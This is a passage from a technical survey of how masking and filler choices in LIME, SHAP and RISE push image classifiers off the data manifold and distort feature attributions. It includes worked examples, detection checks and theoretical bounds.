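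With c = 5 and d = −3, the marginal values are 2.25 for pixel 1 and −1.75 for pixel 2. They correctly add up to 1/2, the amount by which the output rises from its average of 1/2 to 1. But they suggest that pixel 1 strongly raises the output and pixel 2 strongly lowers it. Nothing in the model's behaviour on real pictures supports that, because the whole difference between the two scores comes from its outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

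Outputs of 5 and −3 are possible for a logit but not for a probability. If the model outputs probabilities, c and d lie between 0 and 1, and each pixel's marginal score lies between 0 and 1/2. The impossible pictures can then shift all the credit from one pixel to the other, but they cannot make a score larger than the effect being explained, whereas with logits they can.

A fixed black filler increases the distortion in this example. With r = (0, 0), v({1}) is c and v({2}) is d, and the scores are 4.5 and −3.5. A white filler of (1, 1) reproduces the original picture in every query, so both scores are 0. If the two fillers are equally common among donors, the marginal values are the averages of the black and white results, 2.25 and −1.75.

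The marginal calculation also depends on drawing both pixels from the same donor when both are hidden. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same two-pixel data with a model that multiplies the pixels (c = d = 0). If both pixels come from one donor, the average output is 1/2. If each pixel comes from its own donor, both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the average is 1/4. Each pixel scores 1/4 in the marginal version, which uses one donor, and 3/8 in the product version, which uses separate donors.

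For the multiplying model, the marginal and conditional value functions both score the pixels 1/4 each, even though the pixels are completely dependent, and the same happens whenever c = d. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two functions agree only when the features are independent and otherwise yield different Shapley values. Independence guarantees agreement for every model, but some models get the same scores from both functions without it.

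At c = 1 and d = 0, the model returns pixel 1. The marginal scores are 1/2 and 0, and the conditional scores are still 1/4 each. Someone who wants to know which pixel the model uses will prefer the marginal scores, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the marginal version in general. The example therefore does not show which value function is right.

### From independent to identical pixels

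Real regions are neither independent nor identical. Suppose c = 5 and d = −3 as before, but the pixels are equal only with probability q, and each pixel is still 1 half the time. The difference between the two scores is then (c − d)/2 for the marginal version and (1 − q)(c − d) for the conditional one.

| Probability that the pixels are equal | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
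| 0.5 (independent) | 2.125 and −1.875 | 2.125 and −1.875 |
| 0.9 | 2.225 and −1.775 | 0.625 and −0.175 |
| 1 | 2.25 and −1.75 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the first row, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up a quarter of the data, so the outputs 5 and −3 are ordinary predictions and both versions are right to take them into account. As the pixels become more alike, the conditional scores approach each other because pictures with unequal pixels become rare. The marginal scores hardly change. The difference between the two pixels' marginal scores stays at exactly 4, so it contains no information about how strongly the pixels depend on each other.

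### Grouping as a partial remedy

Grouping the two identical pixels into one superpixel solves the problem in this example. The method then shows or hides both together, so with black, white or marginal filler it never queries (1, 0) or (0, 1). The superpixel gets a marginal score of 1/2, but we no longer learn how the credit divides between the pixels.

LIME groups adjacent pixels of similar colour, which depend strongly on each other, into superpixels and keeps or replaces each superpixel as a whole. RISE's smooth masks provide a similar safeguard. Each cell of the enlarged grid is about 37 pixels wide, so RISE dims neighbouring pixels by almost the same factor and largely preserves the contrast between them.

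Neither method preserves dependence over longer distances. LIME can show a dog's head and grey out its body because they belong to different superpixels. In RISE, two pixels more than about 73 pixels apart share no grid cell, so their brightness changes by unrelated amounts, even if they belong to the same animal. Larger superpixels or grid cells would preserve more dependence but give a coarser map.

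Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, try to avoid this trade-off by grouping regions at several scales. O-Shap first divides the picture into segments along its edges, where brightness changes sharply. For each segment, it runs the classifier with the rest of the picture replaced by a mean value. It then merges adjacent segments with similar outputs, and repeats this until the whole picture is one segment, typically after four or five levels.

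O-Shap then computes Owen values, which average over fewer orders of appearance than Shapley values. Once one region in a group appears, the rest of that group must appear before any region from another group. In the three-region dog example, suppose the head and body form one group and the grass is its own group. The grass can then come before or after the dog but not between its two parts, which rules out two of the six orders. Averaging over the remaining four gives 0.375 for the head, 0.225 for the body and 0.20 for the grass, compared with Shapley values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15.

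With more regions, the restriction also reduces the number of different pictures. If the six regions of the full dog example form three pairs, at most one pair can be partly visible in any query, which leaves 32 of the 64 possible visible sets. For 50 features in a three-level hierarchy, Zhou and colleagues estimate that an exact calculation needs 4,096 evaluations instead of about 10^15.

However, O-Shap still fills the hidden segments with a mean value, so grouping only changes which pictures the classifier receives. A query can still show the dog's head without its body when the dog is the partly visible group. Queries that keep every group whole can also be far from the manifold. Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car was intact when the classifier's probability for it fell almost to zero. Grouping would remove the problem only if the groups were independent of one another and the filler were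 plausible. O-Shap also builds its hierarchy from the outputs for single segments surrounded by filler, so any distortion in those outputs can affect the groups.

Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with SHAP and five other methods on a ResNet-50 and a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The overlap between the highlighted area and the object, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area, was 0.3375 for O-Shap and 0.2780 for SHAP. SHAP did better against rectangular boxes drawn around the objects, with 0.6149 to O-Shap's 0.4707. These scores measure how well a map locates the object, not whether the classifier used it, so an attribution that correctly showed a classifier relying on the background would score badly. A method that follows edges also has an advantage when the target is an outline.

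Ordinary Shapley values can give credit to a pixel that adds nothing when its neighbours are present, because they also average over queries in which the neighbours are hidden. For example, if a detector outputs 1 when either of two pixels is on and 0 otherwise, then with a filler of 0 each pixel gets a score of 1/2, although either one alone would be enough. This weakens one argument for grouping pixels, which is that such redundancy would leave every pixel in an important region with a score near zero.

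### How the independence assumption leads off the manifold

Assuming independence does not alter any picture by itself. It leads off the manifold because it treats certain combinations as possible when they are not. If the visible and hidden regions really were independent, the probability of a complete picture would be a product:

p(x_S, x_S̄) = p(x_S) · p(x_S̄)

Marginal filling replaces the hidden regions of one real image with the same regions from another. If the visible and hidden regions were independent, the probability of the filled image would be the product of their separate probabilities. Both are positive because both sets of regions come from real images, so the filled image could occur in the data, and marginal filling would never produce an off-manifold input. When the regions are dependent, the true joint probability can be zero even though both separate probabilities are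 positive. In the example with identical pixels, a 1 in the first position and a 0 in the second each have probability 1/2. The independence assumption gives (1, 0) a probability of 1/4, but its true probability is 0.

Regions can depend on each other without making any combination impossible. If the two pixels are equal 90% of the time, (1, 0) is rare but still occurs. Marginal filling then produces only combinations that occur in the data. But when the first pixel is visible and has value 1, it sets the second to 0 in half of its queries, although only a tenth of images whose first pixel is 1 have a 0 there. The attribution therefore gives too much weight to unusual inputs, on which the model may have had little training.

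Photographs are closer to the case of identical pixels, because lighting, perspective and the shapes of objects make distant regions depend on one another. Marginal filling therefore produces splices like the face lit from two sides. Frye and colleagues show five more examples made from handwritten digits.

A fixed filler can take an image off the manifold even when all regions are independent, because independence doesn't guarantee that a region could ever look like the filler. Suppose that two independent pixels take only the values 1 and 2. Replacing either one with 0, or with the mean of 1.5, gives an impossible image. Chen and colleagues make the same point about tabular data on people in which gender takes two values, since the mean is half male and half female and matches nobody in the table.

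Black occurs in photographs, so a black filler doesn't always produce an impossible image. But even when the filled image is plausible, the baseline and marginal versions can still give different values. If the two binary pixels are independent, (1, 0) is an ordinary picture. With c = 5, a black filler gives v({1}) = 5, while averaging over both possible values of the hidden pixel gives 3.

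## How can one detect that hiding regions has distorted the predictions?

With two binary pixels, we could list the impossible pictures and work out how each one affected the scores. We can't do this for photographs, and nobody knows what a classifier would output if it used only the visible part of a picture, so researchers have to infer the distortion indirectly. They can check whether the masked pictures differ from the classifier's training images, whether its predictions change in ways that the lost content cannot explain, and whether the attributions change with the filler.

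### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each picture a score for how much it resembles the training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that needs only the classifier's logits z:

E(x) = −T · ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here T is a constant, usually 1, and a lower energy E means a more familiar picture. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 give −12.41. The softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities, so it discards information about the overall size of the logits, which the energy retains. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It was 100% confident about a picture like those in its training set and 99% confident about a house number, which belonged to none of its classes. The energies were further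 apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training pictures, because it raises the logit of the correct class and the energy depends mostly on the largest logit. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, since adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. The case for the energy score is therefore mainly empirical.

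A detector's performance is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of normal pictures that pass as normal against the share of foreign pictures that also pass. The area equals the probability that a random normal picture gets a more normal-looking score than a random foreign one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly. For masked pictures, a value near 0.5 is desirable. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an energy detector reached about 0.90 when telling ordinary photographs from the partly blacked-out ones used in a common test of attributions.

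AUROC alone cannot show whether the classifier's predictions are distorted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, not whether an image is out of distribution. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects get high uncertainty scores, and detectors using these scores separate them from pictures of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Out-of-distribution pictures can also get confident predictions. Across 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution ones.

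The detector is prone to both errors on masked photographs. If the mask hides the dog, a classifier that behaves sensibly has less evidence for any class, and the detector may flag the picture for that reason alone. If the classifier confidently classifies scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle, the logit for that class is large, the energy is low and the detector doesn't flag the picture. A detector trained to spot black squares would avoid these mistakes and reach an AUROC near 1, but it would only show that the squares are present.

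Comparing fillers by AUROC can also mislead because a detector may be more sensitive to some colours than to others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on small artefacts such as ink marks on photographs of skin and artificial squares on chest X-rays. Most detectors did better when the artefact was similar in colour to the region the classifier relied on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one popular detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. To rule out other differences between the photographs, they retested the detectors after recolouring the colour charts visible in some of them. A red filler could therefore look further off the manifold than a black one only because the detector is more sensitive to red. The effect may be weaker for LIME, which hides about half the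 picture, since Anthony and colleagues excluded colour charts covering more than a tenth of the image on the grounds that detectors found those easily in any colour.

### Predictions that drift towards mazes and crosswords

An attribution is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so those can be tested directly. Jain and colleagues, who introduced the term "missingness bias", did this with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks of similar size, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S. They divided each picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed them step by step, in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For both networks, they ranked the squares by salience using a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50. They replaced the missing squares with black ones for the ResNet, but gave ViT-S only the remaining squares, a technique called token dropping.

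The ResNet's predictions on the intact photographs were spread almost evenly over the 1,000 classes. With half of each picture blacked out at random, they were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S's predictions stayed close to uniform.

The ResNet's individual predictions also soon changed, even when the least salient squares were hidden first, while ViT-S's predictions usually stayed the same with large parts of the image missing. To check whether the new predictions were at least reasonable, Jain and colleagues measured how close they were to the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's changed predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S's predictions tended to change to a neighbouring class, for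 example from flatworm to sea slug.

The two networks differ in design as well as in how they lose squares, so ViT-S might be better at recognising objects from fragments. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for ViT-S too, it did worse than with token dropping but still much better than the ResNet, so both the design and the filler matter. They also retrained a ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares blacked out, and it kept its original predictions far longer than the standard one. The visible squares must therefore have contained enough information for a network of that design, but the standard ResNet failed to use it.

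Jain and colleagues found much the same result when they replaced black with the average ImageNet colour, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for each pixel, and also when they tested four other convolutional networks. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it, and very large squares also reduced it. In another experiment, they blacked out only the people in 21,634 photographs. A ResNet-50 trained to list the objects in a picture changed its list of the remaining objects more than ViT-S did.

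### Lost content or added filler

If predictions change because the mask has hidden evidence, hiding the best evidence first should lower accuracy the most. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on a ResNet-50 with regions of different shapes. The table gives the model's accuracy when the hidden regions are filled with black, averaged over the fraction of the image hidden, from none to all.

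| Regions | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of 16 by 16 pixels | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.657 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.767 |

With superpixels, removing the most salient parts harms predictions more than removing random ones, as expected. With squares, random removal does more harm, and lost content cannot explain this. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute it to the shape of the mask, because randomly scattered black squares look like a maze, while the most salient squares mostly form one connected blob. LIME's quickshift superpixels avoid the worst of this effect, but Jain and colleagues still found a substantial bias when images were finely divided into SLIC superpixels.

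Changing the filler while keeping the mask better isolates the filler's effect, because the same content is missing both times. When quickshift superpixels were hidden in random order, Balasubramanian and Feizi's ResNet had an average accuracy of 0.463 with grey filler and 0.395 with black. Missing content cannot explain this difference of 0.068.

The same logic applies to a single picture, even if we don't know which regions matter. Suppose a model gives a masked photograph a "dog" probability of 0.7 with black filler and 0.1 with white. If there is one correct output given only the visible regions, at least one of these probabilities is off by 0.3 or more. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference between the outputs. It can be greater than that, because both outputs may be wrong in the same direction.

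The outline of the mask can matter too. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so covering an object exactly can leave the classifier with a strong hint. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested for this by cutting each object-shaped mask into quarters and moving every quarter to the opposite corner of the picture. This keeps the mask's area and colour but removes its outline. The rearranged mask also uncovers parts of the object, so the change in accuracy is only informative when compared across different ways of hiding the same regions. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, predictions depended much more on the outline with black and grey filler than with a method that kept the filler out of the network's layers. The filler's colour, in contrast, pushed predictions away from the correct class. With black filler over the object, the network often mistook a prairie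 grouse for a black grouse.

### Measuring the shift in predicted classes

To put a number on the drift, one can count how often the classifier predicts each class. Let p_c be the share of intact pictures that it assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked ones. The entropy of the masked predictions is

H(q) = −Σ_c q_c ln q_c

The entropy of the predicted labels across images is highest when the model predicts all classes equally often, at ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 for ImageNet, and zero when every image gets the same label. Jain and colleagues plotted this entropy against the number of squares removed from the images, and it fell steeply for the ResNet.

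Entropy works well if the intact pictures are spread evenly over the classes. If they are not, the masked frequencies need a comparison with the original ones. Sridhar and colleagues define the missingness bias of a classifier as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

Suppose a classifier labels half of all intact brain scans "healthy" and half "tumor", but after masking it labels 90% of them "healthy". The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.51. If the clean frequencies are uniform over K classes, the divergence is ln K − H(q), so it contains the same information as the entropy H(q).

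The measure needs many pictures. The divergence is infinite if the classifier predicts some class on the masked pictures but never on the intact ones. Even without bias, chance makes the divergence positive. For two independent samples of n pictures from the same source, it averages roughly (K − 1)/n, where K is the number of classes, which is about 0.1 nats for 1,000 classes and 10,000 pictures. Comparing two separate batches of intact pictures is a simple way to gauge this chance component, though it is smaller when the same pictures are used with and without masks.

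Any reported value should come with the share of the image that was hidden. Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias at 16 levels, from nothing hidden to fifteen sixteenths, and found that its severity depends strongly on that share.

A more serious problem is that predicted classes can shift for good reasons. Suppose a classifier calls 60% of intact scans "healthy" and 40% "tumour", and is virtually certain each time. If we hide every scan completely, the best possible prediction for each one is 60% "healthy" and 40% "tumour", so the predicted class is always "healthy". The divergence is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 nats, more than in the previous example, even though no better prediction is possible. Sridhar and colleagues partly guard against this by also leaving the centre of the scan visible, where a tumour is most likely to be, but their classifier's predictions still shifted towards "healthy".

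The measure can also miss a bias entirely. A classifier that mistakes cats for dogs and dogs for cats whenever part of the picture is black would score zero on a collection with equal numbers of each, because the errors cancel.

### A sharper check on the average prediction

Much of the trouble comes from counting only the most likely class. Averaging the class probabilities instead gives a stricter standard. The following argument is derived from the law of total expectation, and none of these studies ran it as a test.

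Let f_c(X) be the probability of class c for a random picture X, and choose the visible set S without looking at the picture. With correct conditional filling, the output is v_c(S) = E[ f_c(X) | X_S ]. Averaging this over all pictures gives

E[ v_c(S) ] = E[ E[ f_c(X) | X_S ] ] = E[ f_c(X) ]

So hiding regions should make individual predictions less certain, but the average probability of each class should stay the same. The predictions for the completely hidden scans pass this check, because they average 60% "healthy", as they did before the scans were hidden. A ResNet fails it if it gives "crossword puzzle" a much higher average probability on masked photographs than on intact ones, no matter how much evidence the masks hide.

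If an inpainter drew one filling at a time from the correct conditional distribution, its filled pictures as a group would have the same distribution as real photographs, so the frequencies of the predicted classes would also match. The KL divergence is therefore a fair test of such an inpainter. It is misleading when a method averages over fillings before picking the most likely class, as in the example with the hidden scans.

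The check requires a mask that is independent of the picture. A fixed grid with squares hidden at random meets this condition. Removing the most salient regions first violates it, as does using superpixels, because their borders follow the content. The check needs relatively few pictures because it compares each one with its own masked version. With 2,500 pictures, the standard error of the average change in a class's probability is at most about 0.02.

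A filling method can pass this check and still distort the predictions. In the earlier example with two identical pixels, the model's average output on real pictures is 1/2. With marginal filling and one pixel visible, the average is (1 + c + d)/4, where c and d are the outputs for the two impossible pictures. For c = 5 and d = −3 the average is 0.75, so the check detects the distortion. For c = 3 and d = −2 it is 1/2, so the check misses the distortion, even though the pixels get scores of 1.5 and −1 instead of 1/4 each.

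Sorting the masked pictures by their output closes much of this gap. If the filling is correct, then among all masked pictures with an output of 0.8 for "dog", the intact versions should have an average output of 0.8:

E[ f_c(X) | v_c(S) = a ] = a

In the example with c = 3 and d = −2, showing only the first pixel gives an output of 2 if that pixel is 1, although the output for the intact picture is always 1. For photographs, one would group the masked pictures into bands of similar output and compare averages within each band. If a method uses several fillings per mask, one must average their outputs first. A filler that erased all information and always produced the overall average would still pass this check, so it is best combined with the share of original predictions that masking leaves unchanged.

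Both versions take the conditional value function as the standard. Someone who prefers the marginal version would not regard every failure as an error.

### Attributions that change with the filler

Distorted predictions do not necessarily invalidate an attribution. If black filler lowered every masked output by the same amount, LIME's intercept would change but its coefficients would not. The attribution maps therefore need to be tested separately from the predictions.

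Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight filler colours, including black and white, made by setting each of red, green and blue to zero or full strength. They used 1,000 masks per map and explained the logit of the original class. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the k highest-scoring squares from each map and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of squares in both sets divided by the number in at least one. On the ResNet, the maps agreed hardly more than random maps would.

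The comparison with random maps is essential because chance agreement grows with k. Two random selections of 20 squares out of 196 share about two squares on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05, compared with about 0.34 for selections of 100 squares. Sampling noise also lowers the agreement, since LIME estimates 196 coefficients from 1,000 masks. Rerunning LIME with the same colour but new masks shows how much of the disagreement comes from this noise, and using the same masks for all colours removes much of the noise from the comparison.

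Each filler colour defines its own v(S), so two different maps can both be correct for their own filler. But people usually read an attribution map to learn about the photograph and the classifier, and they can learn little about either from a map that changes almost completely between black and white filler. Agreement between colours is weaker evidence, because the edges of the squares appear with every colour and could produce the same artefact each time. ViT-S with token dropping scores perfectly on agreement because no colour enters the network, so its score is no evidence that its maps are accurate.

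Jain and colleagues' other test, called top-k ablation, removes the k highest-scoring squares and checks whether the predicted class changes. A good map should give the highest scores to the squares whose removal changes the class soonest. They compared four maps for each network: its own LIME map, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from a network of the other design, and a random map.

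On ViT-S, the network's own map changed predictions fastest, followed by its twin's map. The ResNet's map and the random map had little effect. On the ResNet, all four maps changed predictions at about the same rate, and a method that searches for a single best mask instead of sampling many also did no better than random.

The ResNet's LIME maps may still have been useful, because the test blacks out squares too. If almost any pattern of black squares changes the prediction, the test cannot distinguish even a perfect map from a poor one. Jain and colleagues attribute the result to bias in the evaluation. On a ResNet retrained with blacked-out squares, the network's own map did score best, so the test can work on this architecture. But retraining changes the network, so this result does not settle how good the original maps were.

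The filler used in the test can also favour one of the maps. Balasubramanian and Feizi made LIME maps with black and with grey filler, then greyed out the 20 highest-scoring quickshift superpixels in 512 pictures. Accuracy fell to 0.570 for the black-filler maps and to 0.348 for the grey-filler maps. A larger drop counts as a better result, which favours the grey-filler maps because LIME had chosen their superpixels by the effect of greying them out, the same effect the test measured.

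### A procedure for checking a classifier

These tests need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on a model whose internals are inaccessible. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least computation, and to fill hidden regions the same way the planned explanation will.

1. Take a few thousand pictures from the classifier's intended use and divide them with a fixed grid. Hide squares at random, in the proportions that the attribution method uses: about half for LIME and RISE, and everything from almost none to almost all for SHAP.
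2. For each proportion, compare the average probability of every class with its average on the intact pictures. A change of several standard errors points to distortion, and the classes that gain most often reveal the cause, as "maze" and "crossword puzzle" did. Then group the masked pictures by output and compare again within each group.
3. Run the same masks with a second and third filler. Half the largest difference in output is the least error that one of the fillers must have caused.
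4. If outlines of the objects are available, hide only background and count how often the predicted class changes. Some backgrounds really do matter to the classifier, so look at the new classes as well. A change from "freight car" to "passenger car" is easier to explain by lost scenery than a change to "jigsaw puzzle".
5. Compute attributions for about a hundred pictures with several fillers and the same masks, and repeat one filler with new masks. If the maps agree much less across fillers than across sets of masks, the choice of filler is shaping the attribution. If they disagree just as much across sets of masks, use more masks before drawing any conclusion.
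6. Run a top-k ablation with random maps included. If the random maps change predictions as fast as the real ones, discard the test result and return to the choice of filler.

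## When do off-manifold inputs make an attribution wrong?

A filler can distort a classifier's predictions without distorting the attribution, because some errors cancel when a method combines the predictions into scores. Scores computed from wrong predictions can therefore be right, although Sridhar and colleagues sensibly argue that such scores cannot be trusted. To show that a score is wrong, we have to know the right answer, so most of the evidence comes from artificial data or altered photographs.

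### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

LIME, SHAP and RISE all calculate each score as a weighted sum of outputs, a property that Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use to analyse such methods together. Suppose the correct output for a visible set S is v(S) and the filler adds an error e(S). Because the scores φ are weighted sums,

φ(v + e) = φ(v) + φ(e)

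The error in the attribution is therefore the attribution of the error, and we can calculate it for different kinds of error.

A constant error does as little harm in SHAP as in LIME. If black filler lowers the output by 0.10 whenever anything is hidden, SHAP adds the 0.10 to the contribution of whichever region is revealed last. With 50 regions, each is last in 1/50 of the possible orders, so every score rises by 0.002 and the ranking stays the same.

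An error can also grow with the number of hidden regions. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to predict "dog" when a picture contains many random black pixels. If each black superpixel added 0.01 to the probability of "dog", every Shapley value and LIME coefficient would be 0.01 too low. The ranking would again be right, but regions that raised the probability by less than 0.01 would appear to lower it.

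The ranking can change only if the error depends on which regions are hidden. In the three-region dog example, the classifier gave "dog" a probability of 0.50 with the head and body visible, and 0.90 with the grass also visible. Suppose the filler alone caused this difference, so the correct output for the head and body is also 0.90, and the other seven outputs are correct. The Shapley values should then be 0.467 for the head, 0.317 for the body and 0.017 for the grass. The calculated values were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, so one wrong output made the grass's value about nine times too large.

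Research on tabular data suggests when to expect errors of this kind. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines importance scores that depend on shuffling one column of a table, which breaks its link with the other columns just as marginal filling does. It used test data generated from a linear formula with ten features and known coefficients, so the correct ranking was known. Shuffling was misleading when the features were correlated and the fitted model was flexible. A linear model applies the same formula away from the data, but a flexible model's predictions there can be almost anything. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also blame extrapolation for the flaws in such scores. Both conditions hold when a neural network is applied to photographs, because the pixels are correlated and the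 network is flexible.

### Splices that look like outliers

Frye and colleagues built a test in which they knew why the model should make each prediction. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden variable, which was either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest, found the outliers with 100% accuracy.

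An input is an outlier because its first five features break the pattern, so Frye and colleagues counted an outlier's attribution as wrong unless those five had the highest Shapley values. With marginal filling, about a quarter of the attributions were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest (a standard deviation of 0.15). In one example, the seventh feature scored higher than three of the first five. Conditional filling produced far fewer errors at every noise level. They knew the distributions and sampled from them directly, so neither result depends on a learned model of the data.

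The errors arise because splicing creates outliers. If an outlier's first five features are close to 1 and its other fifteen are close to 0, it looks normal when only some of the fifteen are visible. But half of the donors have a hidden variable of 1, so marginal filling puts values near 1 next to the visible values near 0, and the forest flags the result. When Frye and colleagues plotted the forest's outputs for visible sets without any of the first five features, the conditional outputs matched those for real data, while the marginal outputs had a very different distribution.

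A simplified version, with no noise and a detector that outputs 1 if any two features disagree and 0 otherwise, can be worked out by hand. With conditional filling, the output stays close to 0 until the visible set includes at least one of the first five features and at least one of the other fifteen. The feature that completes this pair gets the credit. A random order starts with one of the fifteen three times out of four, and one of the first five then completes the pair, so the first five share three quarters of the credit. With marginal filling, the first feature to appear raises the output to 1/2, because it disagrees with half of the donors.

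| Filling | Score of each of the first five | Score of each of the other fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.150 | 0.017 |
| Marginal | 0.100 | 0.033 |

With marginal filling, this perfect detector still ranks the right features first, but the difference between the groups is half as large. A real forest's output does not change equally for every mismatch, and this unevenness can reverse a small difference more easily than a large one.

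The attributions were still informative despite the two-thirds error rate. An attribution counted as wrong if it misplaced even one feature, and a random ranking would put the right five features on top only once in 15,504 attempts. Outlier detection is also an especially hard case for splicing, because the model is meant to detect unusual combinations. The forest correctly flagged many of the splices, and the attribution still came out wrong. An image classifier has a different task, so its error rate could be quite different.

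### Attributions that rest on nearly complete pictures

Frye and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a version in which every pixel is either black or white. They computed Shapley values for single pixels and measured how much sets of visible pixels of each size contributed to those values on average.

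With marginal filling, the contributions came mainly from large visible sets, in which few pixels had been replaced. With conditional filling, much smaller sets also contributed. Frye and colleagues conclude that the network can make useful predictions on spliced digits only when the splicing is minimal. Its output on a heavily spliced digit is uninformative, so revealing another pixel has little consistent effect on that output.

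The Shapley formula gives visible sets of 100 pixels the same total weight as sets of 700. If the heavily spliced digits contribute almost nothing, the attribution mainly describes what a pixel adds to a digit that is already nearly complete. A user who reads it as an average over all levels of completeness will misinterpret it.

However, this experiment has no known right answer, and part of the difference between the two versions follows from their definitions. A few pixels often reveal the digit, so later pixels add little with conditional filling. Frye and colleagues found that the conditional maps showed the pen strokes more clearly, but a clear map can still misrepresent the network.

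If photographs behave like these digits, the consequences are worse for LIME and RISE than for SHAP, because LIME and RISE almost never query the model with a nearly complete picture. The comparison is only rough, because Frye and colleagues replaced scattered single pixels, which breaks up a shape far more thoroughly than hiding whole superpixels does.

### Same predictions, different attributions

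In the two-pixel example, the model's outputs for two impossible pictures determined the marginal scores. More generally, suppose any two models give the same output for every picture that could occur. The conditional value function averages outputs over only those pictures, so both models get the same attributions. Baseline and marginal filling also use the models' outputs for impossible pictures, which can differ, so the attributions can differ too.

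Researchers have built models whose off-manifold attributions hide what the models rely on.

Lin and colleagues put a limit on how far the attributions of two models f and f′ can diverge. Their theorem states that

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖₂ ≤ h · D(f, f′)

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores. With d regions, h is 2√d for Shapley values and √d for RISE. The removal method determines D, the largest difference between the models' outputs:

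- With baseline or marginal filling, D is the largest difference on any input at all.
- With conditional filling, D is the largest difference on the data manifold.

If two models' outputs differ by at most D on every input a method uses, their values of v(S) also differ by at most D. A Shapley value averages differences between two values of v, so it differs by at most 2D between the models, and the vectors of all d Shapley values are at most 2D√d apart in Euclidean distance. For 50 regions and two models that differ by at most 0.001 on real pictures, the conditional attributions are at most about 0.014 apart. Agreement on real pictures gives no such guarantee for baseline and marginal filling.

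Lin and colleagues also cover the cases in between. Let Q be the probability that a filled picture lies in a region where the models differ by at most ε. For probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1, a slightly tightened form of their bound is

|v(S) − v′(S)| ≤ ε · Q + (1 − Q)

With ε = 0.01, the two values can be at most 0.06 apart if 95% of the filled pictures lie in that region, but up to 0.90 apart if only 10% do. An imperfect filler can therefore still help, but one whose pictures are nearly always off the manifold provides almost no protection. These are worst cases, and Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative. Two models that could differ widely off the manifold may differ very little in practice.

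Different attributions for two models aren't necessarily wrong. Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions on data in which the first two features were identical. One model gave the first feature a coefficient of 5 and the second a coefficient of 0, and the other swapped these coefficients. The attributions hardly differed with conditional filling. They could differ greatly with baseline and marginal filling, but the models did use different features.

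Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, found errors with both interventional filling, a family that includes marginal filling, and conditional filling. Their model took two features with a correlation of 0.85 and returned the first. They then altered the model so that its outputs depended strongly on the second feature outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Interventional filling gave the second feature the larger score for more than half of the 500 points they explained, which never happened before the alteration. Conditional filling ranked the second feature first for over 30% of the points even on the original model, which ignores that feature. The conditional scores for that model are x₁ − 0.425x₂ for the first feature and 0.425x₂ for the second, and calculating the share directly from these gives 32%.

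Lin and colleagues prove a second bound, for small changes to the picture instead of the model, which gives conditional filling a weaker guarantee than baseline or marginal filling. For all three, the bound depends on how steeply the model's output can change, but for conditional filling it also depends on how quickly the likely hidden content changes with the visible content. When regions are strongly dependent, a small change in what is visible can make very different hidden content likely.

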